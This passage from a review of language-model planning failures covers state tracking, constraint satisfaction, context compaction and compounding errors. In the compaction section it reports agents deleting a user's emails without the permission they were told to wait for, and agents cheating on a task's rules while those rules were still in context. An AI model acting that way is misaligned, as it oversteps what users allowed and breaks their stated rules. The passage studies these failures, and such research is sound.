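More importantly for practice, it concerns inputs of unbounded length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that the theory assumes a transformer can read arbitrarily long inputs, while a real context window has a fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens. For any fixed maximum, a transformer with enough layers can track the state. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer with $d$ layers can follow any given system with finitely many states through sequences of up to $2^{(d-9)/4}$ symbols. That is 1,024 symbols for 49 layers, and every four additional layers double that length. The result shows only that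 suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

A task's notation also affects its difficulty. Merrill and colleagues proved that following chess moves is as hard as following the parcels if each move lists only its starting and target squares. The move "a8 to a7" doesn't name the piece, so a reader has to know what was on a8. They give a sequence of twelve legal moves that only swaps two black pieces.

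By contrast, actions in a PDDL plan usually set a new value that doesn't depend on the current state. `(drive truck1 paris london)` names the truck and both cities, so it puts the truck in London regardless of what came before. The truck's location at step 900 depends only on the most recent action that moved it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that an idealised transformer can look up the latest value of this kind with one layer. The five-object theorem therefore doesn't rule out tracking the state in ordinary Blocksworld or logistics tasks. It would apply to instructions such as "exchange whatever is in bays 1 and 3", and to PDDL actions whose effects depend on the current state. Choosing the right action is a separate and usually harder problem.

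### Writing the state down

The limit also depends on the model answering immediately. It disappears if the model can write intermediate steps first, a practice called chain of thought.

Each layer of a transformer can use the output of the layer below it at earlier positions, but not the output of the layers above it. When the model has worked out an arrangement of parcels in its top layer, the lower layers at later positions cannot use it. Once the model writes the arrangement as text, such as "C B A D E", the lower layers receive it as input. The next update then needs only that line and one more exchange, which is a small, fixed amount of work however long the sequence is.

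Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem relates the amount of writing to the problems a transformer can solve. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the model may write before answering. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

The left-hand class contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The middle class contains those that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens. The right-hand class contains those that a Turing machine can solve using about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. So a transformer can imitate $t$ steps of computation by writing $t$ tokens.

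The problems a model can solve depend heavily on how much it writes. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which it would help. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the model can track any system with finitely many states, including the five parcels with their 120 possible arrangements. If the number can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. General planning is PSPACE-complete and so probably lies outside P, in which case neither written steps nor an outside record would make every planning task tractable.

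The proof constructs the weights by hand and uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation of the model's internal numbers. It therefore shows that a transformer can use its own text as working memory, but not that a trained model will write correct entries or use them well.

### How small trained models do it without writing

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internal workings of models that had learned to track rearrangements of objects. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements for three objects and another million for five. They fine-tuned small models, mostly one with 160 million parameters, to give the current arrangement after each step without writing out any reasoning.

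The researchers mainly used probes and activation patching. A probe is a simple classifier for predicting the arrangement from the model's internal numbers at a given layer. In activation patching, the researchers change the start of a sequence, copy in internal numbers from the original run, and see which copies restore the original answer.

Li and colleagues found that the length of sequence the model had resolved roughly doubled with each layer, as it would if the model were combining neighbouring rearrangements the way the two helpers did above. They found no evidence that the model simulated the rearrangements one at a time, which would require another layer for each one.

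Some models used a variation on this method. They first worked out whether the number of two-object swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then found the right one among the rest. Which method a model learned sometimes depended only on the order of the training examples. Both kinds of model were almost perfectly accurate on sequences up to about the length of those they were trained on, but their accuracy fell steeply beyond that. Models that started with the even-or-odd test were generally less accurate on the longer sequences.

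So a transformer can hold a state without writing it down, but these models rebuilt it by a method that works only up to a certain length. The models were very small by current standards, and Li and colleagues trained them specifically for this task. It is still unknown whether large models use the same methods to follow a situation described in ordinary language.

### State tracking in models from 2026

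The paper that classifies kinds of state tracking also introduces a test called StateBench. In each problem, the model is given starting values for 2 to 16 variables and a series of up to 64,000 updates, and must work out the final values. The researchers tested four models released in September 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Kind of update | Example with parcels | Result on long inputs |
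|---|---|---|
| A value that never changes | Bay 1 holds A throughout | Strong |
| A stated new value | Put A in bay 1 | Strong |
| A change relative to the old value | Add 5 to the number in bay 1, starting again from zero at a maximum | Falls to chance |
| A value copied from elsewhere | Exchange the contents of bays 1 and 3 | Falls to chance |

On relative changes and exchanges, the models did no better than guessing once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. That is very roughly several hundred to a few thousand updates, judging by the usual length of the benchmark's problems.

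Earlier mistakes matter less in the two easy kinds because a new value overwrites them. The researchers found that altering a variable could change the final answer at a median of 8% of steps for the easy kinds and about 75% for the hard ones.

The drop probably occurred because the models either did not write out thousands of updates or made a mistake while doing so. It's hard to tell which, because the paper doesn't report how much reasoning the models could do or whether they had tools. A model that could run code could do the task easily. The theoretical limit does not explain the drop, since the same paper proves that an idealised transformer can follow relative changes through inputs of any length without writing anything, and with enough written steps it could follow exchanges too. The study did not include stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

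Some of the difficulty comes from reading the updates, at least in smaller models. The researchers gave open models with up to 7 billion parameters the same updates in six formats. The models did much better with sentences about "special magic numbers" than with instructions for filling in a spreadsheet.

These results fit the very long valid plans that Corrêa and colleagues obtained from GPT-5, since actions in such plans mostly set new values outright. Everyday planning involves more of the harder updates, such as those that depend on the old value. Each purchase changes a running budget this way, and so does moving every later appointment in a schedule back by half an hour. If StateBench is a good guide, models that keep track of where everything is could still lose track of money or time in a long task, though so far this is an inference from an artificial test.

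### Telling a model to restate the state

Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, tested whether older models plan better when a prompt makes them write the state down. Their method, AoT+, builds on the earlier Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT), whose prompts contain worked examples of a search, including wrong turns and returns to an earlier point. AoT+ adds a restatement of the current state at intervals. In Blocksworld, a line such as "A on table, D on table, C on B on table" appears after every two actions or so. In logistics, a list of vehicles and undelivered packages appears after each delivery.

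Sel and colleagues compared this with ordinary step-by-step prompting and with LLM-Modulo, a system in which an outside checker reports errors and the model tries again. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, first in Blocksworld, then in logistics.

| Model | Step by step | AoT | AoT+ | LLM-Modulo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 / 14 | 45 / 24 | 82 / 80 | 82 / 70 |
| GPT-4o | 34 / 16 | 43 / 34 | 73 / 70 | 48 / 56 |
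| Claude (version not given) | 43 / 27 | 66 / 41 | 82 / 53 | 19 / 26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 / 16 | 25 / 24 | 46 / 57 | 0 / 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25 / 5 | 35 / 32 | 77 / 75 | 34 / 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 / 2 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 14 | 0 / 4 |

AoT+ also uses partly random search examples, unlike AoT, so Sel and colleagues tested the two changes separately. With GPT-4 in Blocksworld, restating the state alone raised the score from 44% to 84%, while the partly random examples alone left it unchanged, so restating the state accounts for essentially all of the gain.

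Another test, on 200 logistics tasks, compared the state that Llama 3.1 70B assumed at each point with the state its actions would have produced. The model made far fewer errors about the state when it restated the state. This is good evidence that losing track of the state caused many of the older models' failures.

The AoT+ result seems to conflict with the earlier one from Valmeekam and colleagues, whose prompt made GPT-4 write the state before and after every action but barely improved its score. Their prompt had a single worked example and no search, so writing the state may help mainly when the model can also detect a dead end and backtrack. The examples in AoT+ may also teach a good strategy. Five of its six Blocksworld examples put every block on the table before building anything, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often does.

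Sel and colleagues say that AoT+ matches or beats methods with outside checkers. These GPT-4 results support the claim, since AoT+ tied in Blocksworld and led by ten points in logistics. It also used fewer tokens, about 2,100 per Blocksworld task against about 6,500 for LLM-Modulo.

AoT+'s wider leads over LLM-Modulo on other models are less convincing. Claude solved 43% of the Blocksworld tasks with ordinary prompting but only 19% with LLM-Modulo. A sound checker cannot turn a valid first attempt into a failure, so the prompts or code in that comparison must have worked poorly with Claude. Sel and colleagues note that LLM-Modulo's developers had optimised it for GPT-4. The percentages also don't reflect the assurance that any plan a sound checker accepts is valid. With AoT+, about one in five of GPT-4's plans were invalid, and nothing flagged them.

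One worked example in the AoT+ prompt shows how a written record can go wrong. In step 6, truck T2 drives from location L2-1 to L2-0, but every later summary still lists it at L2-1. The plan remains valid only because no later step uses that truck.

All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and reasoning models now write out their work at length without such a prompt. But telling a model to track the state can still help. In Lu and colleagues' simulated kitchen, this instruction cut GPT-5.4's impossible steps by more than half.

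### What a program's record could add

A model that can write out enough intermediate steps can in principle track any state that a program can track in polynomial time. In practice, a program is more reliable because it still makes the same update correctly after a thousand repetitions. A program that applied the effect of each action would have moved T2 to L2-0. With such a program, the model would not have to write out thousands of intermediate states, and the result could be kept after the model call ends.

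To do this, the program needs a description of what each action does. If it only stores the model's output, it will also store errors such as "T2 at L2-1". The record will outlast the conversation, but it will be no more accurate than the model's own notes. The benefit should be greatest where the program can compute an entry, such as the balance of a budget, or get it from a source other than the model, such as a hotel's booking confirmation.

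## Plans that break stated constraints

An itinerary can cost too much even if a traveller could carry out every step. Most real requests contain several constraints on the whole plan, such as a budget and a rule about pets.

### Why meeting all of them is hard

If a planner meets each of $n$ constraints with probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent, it meets all of them with probability $p^n$. With ten constraints and $p = 0.95$, that is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so about 40% of plans would break at least one constraint. With twenty constraints, about 64% would. To meet all ten constraints in 95% of plans, the planner would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

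Suppose a model meets each of ten constraints in 95% of its plans. The share of plans that meet all ten could be anywhere from 50%, if no two failures fall on the same plan, to 95%, if all the failures fall on the same plans. Failures on different constraints are rarely quite independent, so high scores on single constraints aren't enough to work out how many plans are usable.

Fixing one violated constraint can also break another. For example, a traveler wants exactly three nights in Chicago with a dog, for at most $1,000. The first draft of the plan has $500 flights and a hotel that accepts dogs for $200 a night. This totals $1,100, and cutting a night to meet the budget would break the three-night requirement.

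| Plan | Cost | Within budget | Dog allowed | Three nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | $1,100 | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Switch to a $150 hotel without dogs | $950 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Switch to a $120 hotel with a four-night minimum | $980 | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Keep the first hotel, take a $380 train | $980 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each cheaper hotel brings the plan within budget but violates another constraint. The repair that works is to keep the expensive hotel and change the transport. A planner that fixes one violated constraint at a time, without rechecking the others, can keep returning to the same violations.

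### TravelPlanner and GPT-4

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,225 travel requests built around this difficulty. Each request is for a trip of three, five or seven days to one to three cities. An agent has six tools for searching nearly four million records on cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, and a notebook for storing what it finds. People wrote a valid plan for every request, and the researchers set each budget from the cost of that plan, so every request has a solution but may leave little money to spare.

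The benchmark has three kinds of constraint:

- Hard constraints come from the request: the budget, the type of room, house rules such as "no pets", cuisine and means of transport.
- Commonsense constraints go unstated. There are eight, including staying somewhere every night, keeping each day's activities in that day's city, never repeating a restaurant and respecting a hotel's minimum stay.
- Environment constraints come from the data, as when no flight exists on the chosen date. The benchmark does not score them separately.

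When the models had to gather the information themselves, the best one, GPT-4-Turbo, met every constraint in 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, and the other four never did. In an easier setting, the researchers supplied the destination cities and all the necessary information.

| GPT-4-Turbo on the test requests | Gathers information | Receives information |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense constraints met, counted singly | 63.3% | 80.6% |
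| Plans meeting all commonsense constraints | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Hard constraints met, counted singly | 10.5% | 44.3% |
| Plans meeting all hard constraints | 5.5% | 23.1% |
| Plans meeting everything | 0.6% | 4.4% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider constraints together. However, independent failures would explain much of the gap between how often plans meet each constraint and how often they meet all of them. Multiplying GPT-4-Turbo's success rates on the eight commonsense constraints gives roughly 2% when the model gathers the information itself and 12% when it is given the information. These figures are close to the observed rates of meeting all eight, 2.0% and 15.2%. The calculation doesn't rule out problems from interactions between constraints, because those interactions may already lower the individual success rates.

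The errors suggest trouble with constraints that span several decisions. Even with all the information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo met minimum-stay requirements in only about a third of its plans and stayed within budget in 25% to 37%, depending on the difficulty of the request, but it chose a sensible route between cities in 99%. A simple program that always took the cheapest option met 52.4% of hard constraints, more than GPT-4-Turbo in either setting, though none of its plans met all the commonsense constraints.

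Xie and colleagues attribute models' trouble with budgets and minimum stays to writing one token after another without comparing different ways the plan could continue. That explanation fits models that answer immediately better than it fits reasoning models, which can draft a plan, add up the cost and start again.

Other failures had little to do with constraints. Agents kept searching for flights in the wrong year, used one flight number for both the outward and return flights, or recognised the need to save money and then picked expensive options. On seven-day trips, GPT-4-Turbo's notebook held an average of 0.8 flight searches, while the human plans needed four. The agents thus had an external record from the start but often put too little in it.

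### ATLAS: listing the constraints first

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, describe a Google system that makes the list of constraints a separate product. (It is a different system from Geng and Chang's ALAS.) ATLAS treats a trip as a set of slots, such as lunch on day one, each with a set of available options and constraints on how they combine. It works in a cycle:

1. A search agent looks up flights, hotels and so on, and stores the options.
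2. A Constraint Manager reads the request and the options and lists the constraints. Explicit ones come from the request, such as a budget, or from the search results, such as a minimum stay. Implicit ones come from common sense, such as ending the trip where it began.
3. A Planner chooses an option for every slot.
4. A Checker compares the plan with the list. If it finds a violation, the Planner gets the details and tries again, with up to three checks per search.
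5. If the Checker judges that no valid plan exists among the stored options, or the checks run out, a Search Advisor suggests what to look for next, such as hotels in another city. The cycle can repeat up to ten times.

All five parts are language models, so the Checker is not guaranteed to be sound, and its verdict that no plan exists is not a proof. Choi and colleagues suggest adding a formal solver in future work.

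The table compares ATLAS with other agent methods on the same two models. It shows the percentage of plans that met every constraint, first on the 180 validation requests and then on the 1,000 test requests. Reflexion has an agent criticise its failed attempt and try again, and PMC divides the task among several agents.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 20.6 / 19.5 | 11.7 / 10.4 |
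| ReAct with Reflexion | 22.2 / 22.7 | 10.0 / 9.1 |
| PMC | 23.3 / 21.1 | 14.4 / 12.1 |
| ATLAS | 44.4 / 35.0 | 23.3 / 18.0 |

Choi and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed or limited, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on the validation requests. Without the Constraint Manager, the success rate fell from 44.4% to 30.0%. With one search and one plan, the system succeeded about a fifth of the time. One check raised that to 29.4%, three to 31.1% and five to 32.2%. Further checks add little when the stored options contain no valid plan. Allowing up to five new searches raised the rate from 31.1% to 44.4%.

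The Constraint Manager's list is a kind of external state, so the 14 points it adds are some evidence for keeping one. But the manager also infers unstated constraints, and the experiment does not separate the effect of discovering constraints from the effect of remembering them. Many of the remaining failures broke two rules that a real traveller might not care about: never eat at the same restaurant twice, and never combine flights with driving oneself. The success rate rose to 59.4% when the researchers gave the Constraint Manager both rules, so discovery clearly matters.

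The paper's abstract also reports a rate of 84% for ATLAS, against 59% for ReAct and 27% for a single agent. These rates come from a version with live Google searches, in which the researchers told each system which constraints its plan had violated and let it revise twice. ATLAS's first attempts succeeded 26.1% of the time. This version also left out room types and house rules, which ordinary web searches often do not reveal.

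### Solvers and newer travel tests

A system with a solver has scored far higher on TravelPlanner. According to Choi and colleagues, Hao and colleagues reached 93.9% with GPT-4 by passing the constraints to a satisfiability modulo theories solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic formulas. The solver considers the budget and the hotel rules together, so it avoids repeating the same steps without progress, as a piecemeal planner can. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a survey of agent failures, gives about 65% for the best combination of models and formal verifiers, so the exact figure is in doubt.

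The comparison with ATLAS is also uneven. A solver can enforce only the constraints it is given, and Hao and colleagues' system had the benchmark's rules in advance, while ATLAS had to infer them. Giving ATLAS just two of those rules raised its score by 15 points.

Newer models do better on newer tests, but still break constraints often. On *TREK* (2026), the strongest agent, using GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible itinerary for 46.2% of 533 solvable tasks, while the median agent did so for 6.6%. The strongest agent had most trouble meeting the traveller's needs. Its itineraries were free of invented details in 94.9% of tasks and physically possible in 86.3%, but met all the traveller's stated and unstated needs in only 50.7%. *Trip+* (2026), which spreads requests over several turns of conversation, also found that agents often produced workable plans but lost track of the user's earlier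 requests. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are more recent than the models in these results and may do better.

### Constraints in long texts

Geng and Chang name the loss of information in long texts as one of four causes of failure. If they are right, a budget stated at the start of a conversation may stop influencing the plan many pages later, even though the budget is still in the context window.

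The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle*, a study by Nelson Liu and colleagues of models from around 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. As *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) summarises it, the models answered questions from several documents and looked up values in long lists. They were less accurate when the relevant item was in the middle of the input than when it was near the beginning or end.

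*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this pattern mathematically from the structure of untrained transformers. Training can still weaken it. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that further training on long texts made the model Hunyuan-A13B considerably better at using information from the middle of its input.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* by hiding a school mathematics problem among other text. When that text was 64,000 tokens of other problems and their worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100% at the end and 68% in the middle. Three other models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, scored at most four percentage points lower in the middle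 than at the end.

All four newer models did worse when the surrounding problems had no solutions, losing 16 to 56 points of accuracy on problems in the middle. Some of this may be confusion about which problem to solve. In the five older models, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem. In a shorter, 8,000-token text, repeating the target problem at the end brought all nine models back to within four points of their usual accuracy. A system that keeps a list of constraints could likewise repeat the list just before the model plans.

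Models can also stop obeying instructions to avoid something while still following instructions to do something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compared the two. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 of a conversation to 20% at turn 25, while it kept following the positive instructions throughout. This may be because following a positive instruction, such as including a status line, leaves an example in every reply that prompts the model to continue, while obeying a prohibition usually leaves no such example.

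### Rules lost when a program shortens the history

Agents that work for hours produce more text than a context window can hold. When the window is nearly full, the program running the agent usually has a model summarise the work so far, deletes the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary omits a rule, that rule is no longer in the context.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined summaries from agents that had to rebuild a program from its observable behaviour. The task had three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, a summary by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 of the three rules, one by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and one by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7, although the instructions for summarising explicitly asked the models to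 include lasting constraints. The number of missing rules rose from about one after the first summary to about two after the tenth, because each new summary drew on an earlier one.

These losses can easily go unnoticed. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on the tasks no matter how early compaction began. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but no file contained the rules.

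In real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of users' constraints. They lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but about 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 17% of rules survived on average. Its tests mostly used smaller models and put a single rule at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, so the real sessions are probably a better guide to everyday use.

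### Missing constraints and ignored ones

An agent may break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context, or because it fails to apply a rule that is still there. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these cases. They asked an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for permission before deleting any. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

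The summary had kept the rule in 25 sessions and dropped it in 75. Unauthorised deletions occurred in 2 of the 25 sessions with the rule (8%) and 28 of the 75 without it (37%). *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar split with other models and rules, with no violations when the rule remained and a 38% violation rate when it did not. Most of the violations in both experiments therefore came from missing rules.

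Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some summaries had recast the job as deleting emails, which conflicted with the restated rule.

Wang and colleagues then tested a separate record. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting rule into a list, which the program attached to every summary. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the rules. When a model had to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, the list raised the share of correct choices from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. This is strong evidence that a record solves the problem of missing rules, although choosing between two labelled options is easier than obeying a rule in the middle of a task.

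An external record helps less with rules that are already in the agent's context. In Salle and colleagues' runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, while all three rules were still in context. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) placed identical instructions in different parts of the context and found that compliance ranged from 26% to 65%. Repeating the instructions produced the highest rate, but what an instruction required mattered about four times as much as its position.

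In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Agents could consult the handbook at any time, and a program checked an average of 12.7 criteria per task. The best of thirty configurations, using Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of attempts. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the leading scores.

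Those two results are about what we would expect if an agent met or missed each constraint independently. An agent that meets each of 13 criteria 92.5% of the time would meet all 13 in 36% of attempts and miss at most one in about 75%. It would therefore fail most tasks that require meeting every criterion, even though it is fairly reliable on each one.

In some of the failures, the agents lost track of rule details, which a record might prevent. In others, an agent ran a check the handbook required and then acted against the result. A reminder would probably not have helped, because the agent had just applied the rule. Preventing that kind of error takes a program that can block the action.

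## Errors that accumulate over many steps

Long plans are harder to get right than short ones for the same reason that ten constraints are harder to meet than one. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the plan, a planner that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes an $n$-step plan correctly with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

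Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps $H$ at which the success rate drops to a chosen level $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

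Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes it feasible to complete tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

### LeCun's argument and its assumptions

Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this kind of reasoning to argue that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". "Auto-regressive" means the model writes its answer token by token. If every token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. Training can make $e$ smaller, but for any fixed $e$ above zero, the probability of staying correct approaches zero as answers get longer. LeCun repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

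The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that nothing corrects an error once the model has made it.

Without the second assumption, a model that catches and corrects 90% of its errors would cut the 1% error rate to 0.1% and raise success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a forum discussion, argues that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning and then revise it. An impossible action in a draft plan does no harm if the model removes it before answering, but a payment that an agent has already made is harder to reverse.

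The 90% figure is only an illustration. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites a comparison of three older models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors unaided and the most accurate model corrected only 16.7%. At those rates, the chance of success over 100 steps would be between 43% and 48%. Newer reasoning models must do much better than this on some tasks, since GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, which would have a probability of about 3 in 100 million at 99% accuracy per step.

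Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. The error rate may not be constant either. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models it as rising by about 0.1 percentage points per step. If it started at 1%, it would reach 11% by step 100, and the chance of 100 correct steps would be about 0.2%, compared with 37% if the rate stayed at 1%. The paper's illustrative calculations use GPT-4o, which was not trained for long reasoning.

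The formula gives only the chance that some step goes wrong. Geng and Chang also claim that one error spreads to later steps, as a late flight can delay everything after it in a schedule. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data analyses, found many such cases. It defines a cascade error as a turn in which the agent's own work is correct but starts from a wrong earlier result. Of GPT-5.4's failures, 52% were specific to long tasks, a group that includes cascade errors, forgetting earlier information and restoring the wrong version of an analysis. Cascade errors were the largest category in this group across the models tested.

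Recovering from such a failure usually means finding the step where it began. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find that step in failed runs. They could not do so reliably, and they did worse on longer runs. They could much more easily tell whether a run contained an error at all.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

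Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while following the plan. They therefore supplied the plan. Each prompt contains a dictionary that gives every word a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives one word and must add its number to a running total. Suppose the dictionary includes river = 40, chair = −15 and plant = 8:

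| Turn | Word | Correct total | Model's total | Was the addition right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| 2 | chair | 25 | 35 | No |
| 3 | plant | 33 | 43 | Yes, but it started from a wrong total |

When the researchers measure accuracy per turn, the third turn counts as correct even though the whole task has failed. This lets them see whether a model gets worse at the operation itself, not just whether an earlier mistake is still in the total.

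The first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning text. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the small models already have the knowledge the task needs.

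Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 stayed nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose.

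Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. The most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes probably contains more of them. An external record that only shows the model its earlier output at each step may therefore cause new errors as well as preserve old ones.

Reasoning training removed the effect in the models the researchers tested. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. The researchers suggest two explanations: reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing a task rather than for producing plausible text, and the models' input does not include their reasoning from earlier turns, so they reason afresh at each turn.

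For a Gemma 3 model without such training, hiding all but the most recent turns helped considerably. This works because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. It would not work for planning a trip in which day six depends on a hotel booked on day one, unless something kept the booking in the model's context.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning text, even the largest models they tried managed no more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions.

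Addition is an easy case because a model can in principle add many numbers in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are believed not to allow that shortcut. Models could not multiply even two matrices when they answered directly, but reasoning again helped a great deal.

It is less clear how often self-conditioning occurs in real work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed labelled agent failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled it. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but this repetition could also have other causes.

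### Long corridors with only one way to go

*SokoBench* also makes a task longer without making the choices harder, but here the model has to write the plan itself. *SokoBench* uses the simplest possible version of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Each map is a corridor one square wide, with a player (@), a box ($) and a goal (.):

```
#########
#@  $  .#
#########
```

The solution is to move right five times, twice to reach the box and three times to push it. The only ways to fail are to get the number of moves wrong, turn the wrong way, or write something that isn't a solution.

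The researchers used corridors of 5 to 100 squares, each in four orientations, and ran every map eight times. They tested three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. All three did fairly well on short corridors, got rapidly worse beyond about 25 to 30 moves, and failed almost completely on long ones.

The paper describes this as a possible "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity", but its own analysis suggests a simpler explanation, that the models lose count of the squares. A text map shows the length of a corridor only as a row of identical characters, and a model that miscounts by one writes a plan one move too short or too long. Such a plan gets no credit because the scoring requires an exact match. On long corridors, the models also often repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

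Counting is a form of state tracking, and models can lose count in other settings too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment by Pai and Xian in which models carried a written state through 196 dependent tool calls but made mistakes about the current round number, which they had to track implicitly.

The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini external tools, so that it only had to describe the map in PDDL, using a domain file that people had written and checked. A parser checked the description for mistakes, and a conventional planner found the solution. Accuracy declined more gradually with length, but the improvement was modest. The PDDL contained syntax errors in only 7 of 320 runs. In most of the failures, the description was well formed but gave the corridor the wrong length, so the planner's solution was correct for the description but not for the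 actual map.

The result is therefore weak evidence of a limit on planning, and better evidence that a solver cannot make up for a misread problem. Numbering the squares in the map might help a lot, and the paper suggests this for future work. The study did not include the full GPT-5 or any of the strongest models of late 2026.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long plans began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

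Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, they also began writing less reasoning text, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign of fundamental limits on reasoning.

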